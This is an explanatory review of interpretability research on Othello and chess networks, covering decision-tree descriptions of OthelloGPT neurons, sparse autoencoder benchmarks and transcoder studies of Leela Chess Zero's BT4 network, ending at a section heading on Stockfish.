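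Maar had more success with attention. Most attention heads attend either to the current player's earlier moves or to the opponent's, and together they seem to copy each disc's color from those moves. Recent moves and moves that flipped the disc count for more, so the result resembles a weighted average of the disc's past colors. A simplified version of this mechanism matched the real attention layers on 81.8 percent of the occupied squares. Singh and colleagues cite Maar for "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and don't follow rules. That description fits the attention mechanism, but the hypothesis about flipping neurons failed.

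### Predicting every neuron with a decision tree

Interpreting neurons by hand is slow and favors those that look easy to interpret, so Singh and colleagues automated it. They described each board with 320 yes-or-no facts: the state of each square (192 facts), the square just played (64) and the discs just flipped (64). For each neuron, they then trained a decision tree on 6,000 games to predict the neuron's activation from these facts.

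A decision tree sorts boards into groups through a series of yes-or-no tests, with each result determining the next test. For L5N1393, the tree might test whether C0 is empty, then whether D1 is "yours", then whether E2 is "mine". These trees applied at most four tests to each board, which gives at most 16 groups. The predicted activation for a board is the neuron's average activation in that board's group. In layer 5, the trees reached an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45 percent. The neurons in layers 5 and 6 were the easiest to describe. Adding more training games improved the fit only slightly, and two simpler methods, a sparse linear regression and a standard rule learner, did worse.

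Researchers can convert each tree into a readable formula. Each path to a group with high activation becomes up to four conditions joined by AND, and if a neuron has several such groups, the formula joins their paths with OR. Researchers can then enter a capture line and find the neurons whose formulas it satisfies.

To test whether the formulas capture what the neurons contribute, Singh and colleagues replaced the neurons above the 0.7 cutoff with the outputs of their trees, in several layers at a time, excluding layer 7. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead set the same neurons to zero or to their averages, its performance fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

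A second experiment tested individual lines. For each of the 60 playable squares, the team chose two three-square lines that make the square a legal move, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly made one the target and the other the control. They then zeroed the neurons their tool retrieved for the target line and compared boards where only the target line was complete with boards where only the control line was.

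| Effect on the move | Target line, 60 squares | Control line, 60 squares | Target line, 48 squares | Control line, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability (percentage points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

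Singh and colleagues excluded the 12 squares around the center after seeing weaker results there. They suspect that the computation for those squares is spread across more neurons. On the remaining 48 squares, the target move fell below 1 percent of its original probability ten times as often as the control. The difference was fourfold over all 60 squares, which is the safer estimate because the 12 were excluded after their results were known. In either case, the average drop was only about twice as large as for the controls.

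These numbers show that the network uses the neurons to detect their lines but seldom depends on them alone. Even on the 48 squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases. Other neurons may detect the same line, or later layers may compensate. Nanda saw a hint of compensation when, after a change elsewhere in the network, the final MLP layer lowered a move's score by less than before.

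The drop on control boards may have two causes. Some of the neurons may respond to several lines that make the same move legal. Others may be less specific than the query, since the query would also retrieve a neuron that fires whenever the target square is empty. Removing either kind would lower the move's probability regardless of which line made it legal.

### A predictable neuron can have several meanings

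Neither experiment tests whether a neuron has only one meaning. If a neuron fires for two unrelated capture lines, its formula can list both and still replace the neuron without harm. The ablation test wouldn't reveal the second line either, because the control line always led to the same square as the target.

A calculation shows how little R² reveals about this. Suppose that every fact about a square is true on a third of boards, independently of the others, and that a neuron outputs 1 when any of its lines is complete and 0 otherwise. A line that flips one disc is an AND of three such facts. A tree with at most four questions, choosing at each step the question that reduces its error most, would get these scores:

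| What the neuron detects | R² |
|---|---|
| One line that flips one disc | 1.00 |
| Two such lines for the same move | 0.92 |
| Two such lines for different moves, with no square in common | 0.88 |
| Three such lines for different moves, with no square in common | 0.64 |
| One line that flips three discs | 0.33 |

For two unrelated lines, the tree first tests a square in one of them. If the result rules that line out, the three remaining tests are enough to check the other line completely. If not, the tree can still check the first line completely and the second in part, so it makes few errors.

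The facts on a real board are correlated, so real scores will differ, but a polysemantic neuron with two unrelated lines can still pass a cutoff of 0.7, and a monosemantic neuron whose only line is long can fail it. The 913 neurons are therefore predictable but not necessarily monosemantic, and layer 5 could have more or fewer than 913 monosemantic neurons.

The formulas contain better evidence, but Singh and colleagues don't report how many ANDs each one has. Even that count would be hard to interpret, since two ANDs may describe two lines for one move, or a single condition that the tree had to split. Counting the different moves each neuron's formula covers would be more informative. If lines were assigned to neurons at random, 37 percent of lines would share a neuron with another line, by the earlier estimate for a single layer, so there should be many shared neurons unless training separates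 the lines.

A neuron's formula also doesn't describe the neuron's effect, and neurons with nearly the same trigger can have different effects. Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons that best matched "G2 was flipped". Two wrote "G2 is yours" to the residual stream, as expected, and the other two had different functions related to G2.

### The other 1,135 neurons

More than half of the neurons in layer 5 fall below the cutoff. Superposition could explain this, but Singh and colleagues also mention at least three other explanations. One is that some neurons may follow rules too long to express in four questions. A line that flips three or more discs requires at least five facts, and 428 of the 960 capture lines are that long, although the longest are rarely complete. Fitting deeper trees would show how many neurons this explains.

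Other neurons may respond to continuous quantities. The 320 facts don't include the move number, so a tree can only approximate a clock neuron's response from which squares are full. A neuron that responds to a weighted average of past colors would also be hard to describe with four yes-or-no questions. Some computations may also be spread over groups of neurons, as with the three neurons that update the column below A4. Each neuron might then look irregular by itself, even if the group follows a simple rule.

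Superposition is the fourth candidate explanation. A neuron that responded to three or more unrelated capture lines would probably miss the cutoff, as in the table. But chance collisions could also produce such a neuron, since the layer has more neurons than capture lines.

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, nevertheless attributes the limits of the earlier trees to polysemantic neurons. Zhang trained transcoders on a network that plays on a 6×6 board and fitted trees to their latents instead of to neurons. Many of these trees had F1 scores above 0.99, whereas Zhang says the trees of Singh and colleagues reach an R² of at most about 0.8. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of polysemanticity, because Zhang didn't fit trees to the raw neurons of the 6×6 network. Zhang also used a different network from Singh and colleagues, a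 different score, about 700 facts instead of 320, and trees with up to ten questions instead of four.

Zhang's results suggest that sharing is at most part of the answer. In layer 0, 58.1 percent of the transcoder latents had an F1 score above 0.99, but in layer 5, the last layer, only 1.8 percent did. If shared neurons were the main obstacle, separating them into latents should have helped in the late layers too, unless the transcoders failed to find the right features there. Across all layers, Zhang classed 13 percent of the latents as impossible to describe well with the available facts, even with a more flexible method than a single tree. The network also has no obvious shortage of neurons. Each MLP layer has 512, while the 6×6 game has 316 capture lines for its 32 playable squares, by the same count as before.

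## Can sparse autoencoders separate the features of Othello and chess move predictors?

Decision trees describe one neuron at a time, so they can miss a feature spread over several neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could find such a feature because each of its latents has its own direction in activation space. Board games are good tests for SAEs because a short program can check whether a latent is active exactly when, for example, e4 holds an opponent's disc. In Othello and chess, the latents of a good SAE together encode most of the board state, but individual latents match individual squares much less well.

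### Nine board features out of 180

An early test appeared in a 2024 research report, and *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) later reused the report's network design. The test used a newly trained copy of OthelloGPT, with the usual 512 dimensions, and an SAE with 1,024 latents trained on the residual stream after layer 6. It also used linear probes to establish which board facts the SAE could have found. There were 192 candidates, one for each state of each square.

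The criterion was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random board on which the fact is true than to a random board on which it is false. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe directions had an AUROC above 0.9 for 180 of the 192 facts, all except the 12 about the center squares. Only 9 of those 180 facts also had a latent with an AUROC above 0.9.

All nine latents detected empty squares, the easiest kind of fact to compute, because a square is empty until someone plays on it. The best latent for a disc's owner scored 0.86, and it was for a corner, where discs never flip.

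The setup explains part of this result. The new network made illegal predictions 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent for the original, and even the probes misclassified 10 percent of squares. The SAE also used the same weights to detect features and rebuild the activations. Using separate weights and earlier layers, as readers suggested, raised the count from 9 to 33. But the weaker network is probably not the whole explanation, because another group said it found very similar results with SAEs on the original OthelloGPT.

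Readers also raised a more basic objection, that researchers don't get to choose which features a network uses. One latent in the report responded when F2 to F6 all held white discs, and more weakly when E2 to E6 did. If runs of same-colored discs are common, an SAE may do better to represent the runs than the individual squares. The report's author agreed, but thought the result still mattered because the network contained a set of features that people understand, and the SAE found interpretable latents but missed most of that set.

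### Why an SAE may prefer combinations

An SAE can miss features even when the network represents them exactly as researchers expect. One reply to the report attributed this to the sparsity penalty, which is usually the sum of the latents' activations.

Suppose a network stores "e4 is mine" and "e5 is mine" along perpendicular directions of length 1, and each fact is true on a third of boards, independently of the other. One SAE could have a latent for each square, and another could have three latents, for "only e4", "only e5" and "both". Either SAE can reconstruct the activations exactly. When both squares are "mine", the first SAE has two latents active at 1, so its sparsity penalty is 2. The second has one latent active at √2, along the diagonal, so its penalty is about 1.41.

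| | One latent per square | Latents for combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of latents | 2 | 3 |
| Average penalty per board | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| AUROC of the best latent for "e4 is mine" | 1 | 0.83 |
| F1 of the best latent for "e4 is mine" | 1 | 0.80 |
| F1 for "e4 is mine" using all latents together | 1 | 1 |

Training favors the combinations because their penalty is lower. The "only e4" latent is never wrong when active, but it misses the third of cases in which e5 is also "mine", so it would fail the report's 0.9 cutoff even though the SAE has lost no information. The reply therefore predicted that several latents together would classify the board well.

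The example also shows why the number of latents is a poor guide to superposition. The SAE with combinations has three latents in a two-dimensional space, but the network has no superposition, because it has only two features and their directions are at right angles.

### The board-game benchmark

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) developed two measures that can distinguish these cases. They tested SAEs on the original OthelloGPT and on a chess network of the same design, with 8 layers and 512 dimensions. The chess network was trained on 16 million human games from Lichess. Given the text of a game, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", it predicts the next character, and it produces a legal move 99.8 percent of the time. Because people play to win, features about strategy may help it, whereas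 they would not help a network trained on random Othello games.

The team wrote code for about 1,000 board properties:

- For Othello, 128 properties record whether each square holds a disc of the player to move or of the opponent.
- For chess, 768 properties record whether each of the 12 kinds of piece stands on each of the 64 squares.
- Another 140 chess properties concern strategy and legal moves. They cover which squares the opponent threatens, which squares the player can move to, and 12 conditions such as whether the king is in check.

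The team then trained more than 500 SAEs per game, each with 4,096 or 8,192 latents, on the residual stream after the sixth layer.

Coverage measures how well single latents match single properties. Each latent serves as a yes-or-no detector that is "on" above some fraction of its maximum activation. Coverage is the best latent's F1 score for each property, averaged over all properties. In the example with e4 and e5, the "only e4" and "only e5" latents each score 0.8 on their own square, so coverage is 0.8.

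Board reconstruction measures how well the latents together predict the board. On 1,000 games, each latent gets a label for every property that is true at least 95 percent of the time when the latent is on. On another 1,000 games, the measure predicts a property whenever any latent labeled with it is on, and computes the F1 score of the resulting board. In the example, "only e4" gets one label and "both" gets two. The predictions are right on every board, so the score is 1.

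An SAE could instead have a single latent that is on whenever either square is "mine". It is on for every board with the player's disc on e4, but only 60 percent of the boards it is on for have one there. That gives an F1 score of 0.75 for each square, so coverage is 0.75, nearly as high as for the combinations. But the latent is assigned no labels, and reconstruction is 0. Coverage can therefore be fairly high even for a latent that doesn't distinguish between two facts.

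### How much of the board the latents contain

The table gives the best scores for the board properties. As a baseline, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on networks of the same design with random weights.

| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
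| Linear probes, trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage in both games, as the reply to the 9-of-180 report predicted. Karvonen and colleagues explain that many latents detect configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. The 9-of-180 count therefore understates how much an SAE can recover from OthelloGPT. The SAEs still fall short of the probes, so they miss some linearly encoded information.

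The low scores for random weights show that the SAEs detect something the networks learned. The chess scores exclude pieces on their starting squares, because early in a game the position in the text is enough to guess where most pieces are. An SAE trained on the first layer, where probes find little information about the board, scored 0.01 on reconstruction with this exclusion and 0.52 without it.

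The coverage score for Othello is probably too low. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), who used the benchmark's code in *From States to Dynamics*, point out that it ignores empty squares but still divides by 192 properties instead of 128, so even a perfect SAE would get only 0.667. If the published scores contain the same error, correcting it raises the trained network's coverage from 0.52 to 0.78 and the random network's from 0.27 to 0.41. The trained network is then far above the score of a latent that is always on, and the random network is only about level with it. Such a latent would get a little over 0.4, because each player's discs fill slightly more than a quarter of the squares on average.

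Another reason the chess scores are uncertain is that a second table by Karvonen and colleagues gives the best SAEs only 0.67 for reconstruction and 0.41 for coverage on the board properties. Both figures are still far above the random baseline.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post about the benchmark, adds that OthelloGPT's MLP neurons also do quite well on coverage, without any SAE. This fits the finding that short rules describe many of these neurons. The coverage result doesn't show that the neurons are monosemantic, since a neuron that responds to two unrelated squares could score 0.75, like the latent for "either square".

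### Checks, forks and pins

The strategic properties of chess help show whether the SAE failed to capture a feature or the network lacks it. The table gives the F1 scores of linear probes and the best single latent.

| Property | Probe, trained network | Best latent, trained network | Best latent, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The king is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
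| The player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

En passant is the most convincing success. This capture is legal only just after an opponent's pawn has advanced two squares and landed beside one of the player's pawns, so detecting it requires information about the position. Check is less convincing, despite its perfect score, because chess notation usually marks a check with a plus sign. The score for queens is almost no evidence of what the network learned, since a latent from the random network does nearly as well.

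The SAEs fail most clearly on "the player can give check". A linear probe detects this property with an F1 score of 0.93, so the information is in the activations, but the best SAE latent barely improves on the random network. The reconstruction score is also low, at 0.27. Linear probes do poorly on forks and pins, so the SAEs may not be the problem there.

A latent can also look polysemantic because of how researchers describe it. Karvonen and colleagues found one that responded to a knight on e2 or e7. They suggest that it detects an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square in front of the opponent's back row. That square is e7 when White is to move and e2 when Black is, so the latent may have a single meaning. Similarly, neurons that seem to switch colors make sense when the pieces are labeled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

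### Do newer designs do better?

Karvonen and colleagues also proposed p-annealing, which changes the SAE's penalty from the sum of the activations to the sum of their pth powers, with p falling from 1 to 0.2 during training. As p falls, the penalty comes closer to a count of active latents and depends less on how large their activations are. This raised coverage to about the level of the gated SAE, a design that needs more compute and calculates whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. Both designs reconstructed activations with less shrinkage than the ordinary penalty causes.

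A later design, the Matryoshka SAE, trains several nested dictionaries at once, so that the smallest must rebuild the activations without help from the rest. This should encourage general latents alongside specific ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no clear advantage for the design on the board-game tests, though it might have helped if latents for combinations were the main reason for low coverage. On the chess network, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as four other designs with up to 150 latents active at a time, and somewhat worse with more. The paper suggests that the network's small width may be partly responsible, since 150 active latents are already a lot for 512 dimensions.

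SAE design can matter a great deal, though. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on layer 5 of OthelloGPT, each with 8,192 latents. They chose SAEs with similar numbers of active latents, from 184 to 260, because that number affects the scores. Board reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since five of the SAEs came from Karvonen's team and the other three were trained on rescaled activations. But all eight were trained on the same layer of the same network, so the large differences must come from the SAEs and their training. So if one SAE fails to find a feature, that is only weak evidence that the network lacks it.

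Cao and colleagues mainly studied whether activations reveal illegal moves. They measured how much the activation vector changed from one turn to the next, and the change tended to be smaller than usual when a move was illegal. This signal had an AUROC of 0.68 in the residual stream and about 0.75 in the latents of a gated SAE. A linear probe trained on labeled moves reached 0.94 in a separate test. The SAE made the signal easier to detect without labels, but most of the information was available only to a supervised method.

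### Following latents through the layers

Du and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of their version of OthelloGPT, with ten random starts. After the first layer, the best-classifying latents mostly tracked corner and edge squares. After the second and fourth layers, more of them tracked central squares. The AUROC cutoff was 0.7, much more lenient than the 0.9 used in the 9-of-180 report, so the results show which squares the latents carry some information about, not which squares have their own latent.

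The study also reports latents, mostly in layers 2 to 4, for "stability", meaning that a disc can't flip for the rest of the game. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a latent can match stability even though the network represents something simpler. A corner disc is stable as soon as someone places it, so a latent that only detected an occupied corner would get a perfect score for that corner's stability. One of the best latents scored 0.95 for a corner and 0.91, 0.89 and 0.88 for the next three squares along the edge. Scores would decline this way if the latent detected only the corner, since the study's rule counts edge discs as stable when they are next to a stable disc. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the latents may represent edge and corner configurations, and that the results varied between random starts.

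In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) used latents to trace how one layer's output affects the next in a much smaller Othello network, with 6 layers and 128 dimensions. They trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the output of each attention and MLP layer, and found latents for every type of feature that probes had revealed. Early layers had latents for the last move and the discs it flipped, middle layers for the owners of discs, and the last layer for empty squares and legal moves. This doesn't contradict the 9-of-180 report, because finding a latent for every type of feature is much easier than finding one for every square.

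To trace a latent back through an attention layer, He and colleagues held the attention weights fixed, which makes the layer's output a sum of contributions from earlier latents. MLP layers are harder because they are nonlinear. For these, the researchers treated each neuron's output as its input multiplied by a gate, and held the gate at its value for the position being analyzed. For 180 latents, they compared this approximation with the effect of changing earlier latents one at a time. Typically, about four of the five most important contributors were the same under both methods.

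In one position, this method explained how the network computed that a disc had flipped. A latent in the second MLP layer drew mainly on three latents from the first attention layer, which represented the discs from the last three moves. These discs were in a line, and the MLP layer combined the three latents with an AND. The team also noticed that many contributing latents had nearly the same meaning, although the network was trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the only source of the redundancy that Nanda saw in the original OthelloGPT.

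He and colleagues make no general claim from these individual circuits, and they regard their SAEs as poorly trained. About three quarters of the latents never activated, which left roughly 256 in use, and in the later MLP layers the number active at once sometimes approached 128. An SAE could reach those numbers without finding any features, by using 128 perpendicular directions and their opposites as its 256 latents and reconstructing any activation vector exactly with 128 of them. The readable latents show that the SAEs found more than this, but their accurate reconstruction is not evidence that they found the right features.

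### When too many features are present

He and colleagues attribute the dense activations partly to a penalty that was too weak and partly to Othello itself. An SAE works best when only a few features are present at once, but an Othello board holds about 34 discs on average. An SAE limited to 20 active latents can't give each disc its own latent, so it has to combine or omit some discs. The penalty then discourages the single-disc latents that the benchmark rewards.

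Density also seems to be a problem for Cao and colleagues' SAEs on the larger OthelloGPT. The best-scoring SAE of each design had on average 219 latents active at a time, more than six times the average number of discs on the board. Some of these latents may represent legal moves, flips, the move number or features that nobody has listed. Others may be pieces of features that the SAE has split. The benchmark can't be used to distinguish these cases because it scores only the properties on its list.

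A weak SAE, an incomplete list and dense features could each cause a low score, and the evidence suggests that all three contribute. The results from the eight designs show how much the choice of SAE matters. Some latents represent combinations of squares, so a list of single squares is too narrow, and the number of active latents shows that these networks are less sparse than SAEs are designed for. The failure on "the player can give check" has fewer possible explanations, because the list contains this property and a linear probe can read it.

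### Do the chess features outnumber the dimensions?

A high score would not show that a network has more features than dimensions. The SAE that best reconstructs OthelloGPT's board recovers 128 properties, which would fit into 128 of the network's 512 dimensions. It has thousands of latents, but an SAE trained on a network with random weights can have just as many.

In chess, linear probes give better evidence of superposition than the SAEs do. Of the 768 combinations of piece and square, 32 are impossible because pawns never stand on the first or last row. The tests leave out another 32, which are pieces on their starting squares. The remaining 704 properties outnumber the 512 dimensions of the residual stream, and the probes recover the board with an F1 score of 0.98. If they do about as well on rare pieces as on common ones, this network, trained on a single game, has more readable features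 than its residual stream has dimensions. Some of the features' directions must then overlap, which would be superposition in the strong form.

Much of the compression could be easy, however. The white king stands on exactly one square, so only one of its 64 features can be active at a time, like the three states of an Othello square. If there were little noise, two dimensions could represent all 64 as directions spaced evenly around a circle, with a threshold to pick out the active one. To test for the strong form, researchers would need to report probe scores for each piece and square separately, count how many exceed a chosen cutoff, and check that changing the corresponding directions changes the predicted moves.

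## What do the networks inside strong chess engines show?

The chess model in the previous section learned to continue game transcripts, so it had to infer where the pieces stood. An engine's network receives the position as input and has to evaluate it. Good play depends on threats, defenses and plans that no short list of rules covers. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero runs a large network on each position, and researchers have used sparse latents to trace how one version chooses its moves. Stockfish, also open source, runs a small network on far more positions. In an early version of that network, the first layer compressed about 41,000 possible inputs into 256 units.

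### Policy and value outputs

An engine searches a tree of possible moves that is far too large to explore completely. Leela's network guides the search with two main outputs. The policy output gives each move a probability, and the value output scores the position, for instance as the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, describes how such a network learns from games against itself. The policy learns to predict which moves the search will favor, and the value learns to predict the result.

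At each position, the search next explores the move with the highest

Q + c·P·√T / (1 + N)

where Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is its policy probability, N is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose T is 100 and P is 0.3. An untried move then gets a bonus of 3c, but a move with nine tries gets only 0.3c, so its score depends more on what the search has found.

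A policy output requires more detail than a value output. A policy has to distinguish dozens of moves, so the network must keep information about individual squares. A value is a single score that thousands of unrelated positions can share. A value network can therefore discard much of its input, which makes it harder to infer from the input what the network represents.

### How many features Leela's network could need

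Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied BT4, one of Leela's networks. It is a transformer with 15 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. Using only its policy output, without search, BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. It solved 99.6 percent of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7 percent of mate-in-five puzzles.

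BT4 treats the board as a sequence of 64 squares, each with its own vector of 1,024 dimensions. It needs only one direction for "an opponent's knight stands here", which it can use on every square, whereas the transcript model needed a separate feature for each square. The 12 kinds of piece take up at most 12 of a square's dimensions. Even if every square's vector held the whole board, all 768 combinations of piece and square would fit.

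The moves would fit as well. BT4 scores each move from the vectors of its start and end squares, so no single vector has to hold all the moves. Moves from any one square can reach at most 35 others, 27 by queen moves and 8 by knight moves.

BT4 therefore doesn't need superposition to represent facts about pieces and moves, just as OthelloGPT doesn't need it to represent the board state. BT4 might need it for tactics, because the rules of chess don't limit the number of patterns worth recognizing, such as a queen that can give mate because a bishop protects it. Nobody has a complete list of these patterns.

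### Three players rate the neurons

Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder for each MLP layer and a similar sparse replacement for each attention layer. Each latent in the attention replacement has its own attention pattern and carries one number from the squares it attends to. Each replacement has 16,384 latents, of which 30 are active on any square, so the average latent is active on about one square in 546. The training data came from human games on Lichess.

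Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, then scored latents and MLP neurons from 1 to 5. They judged how consistent each one's activations were and how complex the pattern seemed.

| What the players rated | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder latents | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Sparse attention latents | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The attention latents might have scored higher if Lin and colleagues had shown the squares from which each latent drew its information. They hid those squares to keep the comparison blind, but the squares make the latents easier to interpret.

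The large two-point gap between neurons and transcoder latents suggests that training a network on chess alone does not make most of its neurons readable to chess players. Lin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to superposition, but the ratings can't establish this. Other possible causes, as with the OthelloGPT neurons that fit no short rule, are accidental sharing, calculations spread over several neurons, and patterns that the players didn't recognize.

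The comparison also has practical weaknesses. The paper doesn't report how many neurons and latents the players rated, how much they agreed or how much the scores varied. It has no ratings for transcoders trained on a network with random weights, a type of baseline that Karvonen and colleagues used. That baseline would help because the input already contains the pieces, so a latent could be perfectly consistent just by detecting one of them. And because the players rated only one network, we can't tell from the neuron score of 2.05 whether chess neurons are easier or harder to read than those of a network trained on broad data.

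### What the latents detect

Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for selected latents and tested the rules on real positions. They counted a latent as active on a square when its activation exceeded 10 percent of its maximum. Precision is the share of a latent's active squares that fit its rule, and recall is the share of rule-fitting squares on which the latent is active. The table gives some examples, with layers numbered from 0 to 14.

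| Layer and type | What the latent seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, MLP | An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| 0, MLP | One of the player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| 6, MLP | An opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| 8, attention | A square the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| 5, MLP | A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
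| 1, MLP | A square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| 3, MLP | A check that will cost the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| 14, MLP | The square where the network's preferred move starts | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| 14, MLP | The square where the network's preferred move ends | 99.2% | 78.7% |

High precision is more impressive when the pattern is rare. Only one square in 64 is the starting square of the preferred move, so a latent active on random squares would have a precision of 1.6 percent rather than 88 percent. Another latent has a precision of 100 percent for squares of the same color as the player's king, which is less surprising because half the board fits that description.

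A latent with high precision and low recall is usually right when it is active but misses most cases. Lin and colleagues suggest feature splitting as a likely reason, meaning that several latents each respond to a narrower version of the same pattern. At a recall of 1.7 percent, it would take about 59 such latents to cover every starting square, even if none overlapped. Some might respond only to pawn moves, for example, and others only to captures by a knight.

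Such a split doesn't show that BT4 has 59 features for this purpose. As in the example with e4 and e5, a sparse dictionary may assign latents to combinations even if the network represents the parts separately. Alternatively, the written rule may be broader than what the network represents. The two explanations imply very different values of n, and recall alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

The results show that a list of a policy network's features has to include features for future moves as well as the current position. In a mate-in-two position, BT4 correctly sacrificed a knight on g6. Before the knight moved, latents were already active for a rook attack on h4, the mating move that would follow. Lin and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier evidence from Jenner and colleagues (2024) that Leela looks ahead within its network.

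These latents are not a representative sample, because Lin and colleagues selected ones they could interpret. They acknowledge that others remain obscure, especially those that are active on many squares. The replacements are also incomplete copies of the layers, explaining at least 60 percent of the variance in each layer's output.

### A checkmate that several layers support

One case study examines a position in which White's queen can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7, protected by a white bishop on d3. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.75 percent, slightly less than it gives a pawn capture on g7. BT4 finds nearly every mate in one, so this position is an exception and may not be typical of how the network handles these attacks.

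Three attention latents, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry the bishop's influence from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues cut the attention link between those squares for all three latents, the probability of the mating move fell to 23.35 percent. The links contributed to the network's decision, but the decision mostly did not depend on them.

The team then subtracted twice each latent's usual contribution from the residual stream, and the probability fell to 0.7 percent. This is a much stronger intervention than subtracting the contribution once, which would remove it, because the second subtraction leaves an equal signal in the opposite direction. That reversed signal can also cancel similar signals from latents that the team did not touch. The result is good evidence that BT4 uses this direction when it judges the move, but it doesn't show that these three latents carry all the information.

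Lin and colleagues call the arrangement cross-layer superposition, but the term can mislead here. The three latents write to the residual stream in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.82, 0.84 and 0.97, compared with a random baseline of 0.17, so several latents contribute to what looks like one feature. Superposition in the strong form means having more features than dimensions, which is nearly the reverse. If anything, the case is a reason not to count latents as features. BT4's dictionaries contain 491,520 latents in total, from two replacements in each of 15 layers, and some are near copies of one another.

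Other information in the same position was much less redundant. White has a pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate. Taking it off the board made the network choose the mating move with confidence. Removing the contribution of one layer 0 latent on g2, which detects the player's own pawns, had almost the same effect:

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn latent removed on g2 |
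|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

The latent passes this demanding test. Lin and colleagues had described it as a detector of the player's own pawns, and removing it changed all three probabilities much as removing the pawn did. But this is an easy case, because layer 0 works almost directly on the input, before later layers have spread the information.

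A third intervention used a BT4 latent for squares defended by an opposing rook. The rook was on f7, and the latent was active on g7 but not on h7. Copying its activity to h7, as though the rook defended that square too, reduced the probability of the mating move to 9.32 percent. The interventions therefore support specific meanings for several latents, but only in this position.

The study also compared the 100 most influential latents behind each of the network's top two moves in many positions. On average, the two sets overlapped by 7 percent of their combined size, or about 13 latents. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was 1.6 percent, or about 3 latents. Different moves therefore depend on mostly different latents. They may still depend on the same neurons, since latents with separate meanings can come from heavily overlapping sets of neurons.

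### Earlier studies of AlphaZero and Leela

Research on these networks began with probes for human concepts. McGrath and colleagues (2021) studied AlphaZero, the self-taught program on which Leela is based. According to Poupart, they found that the network represented concepts such as attacks and material advantage linearly. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that McGrath's team took their concepts from Stockfish 8, whose handwritten evaluation function scored material, king safety, threats, mobility, passed pawns and control of space.

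These probes show that the information is readable. Material advantage is a weighted count of the pieces, so a linear probe could compute it directly from the input. A concept that depends on how pieces interact is a much better test of what the network computes. Probing for either kind of concept does not show how many features share a dimension.

Human concepts also don't cover everything these networks represent. Lin and colleagues credit Schut and colleagues (2025) with finding concepts in AlphaZero that were specific to the machine but that people could learn. Schut and colleagues compared positions along a good line of play with positions along a worse one, rather than looking at each position alone.

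Poupart applied the same idea to SAEs on an older Leela network. Each SAE received the activations for the current position and a later one, taken from either a better or a worse line. Training split the latents into a common group, which should be the same for both lines, and a contrasting group, which should differ. Poupart presents hand-picked latents that seem to respond to a piece's safety and to threats by a rook.

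In the quantitative test, the latents contained little information about which line was better. A linear probe was trained to predict from the latents whether the later position came from the better line. Its precision was 0.575 with the contrasting latents and 0.541 with the common ones, where guessing would give 0.5 if both kinds of line were equally frequent. The paper's text says the common latents did better, but its table shows the opposite.

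Poupart also reports that one latent can look different for White and Black, because Leela's input turns the board around when Black is to move. The Othello neurons that seemed to change color had a similar explanation.

### Stockfish's small evaluation network

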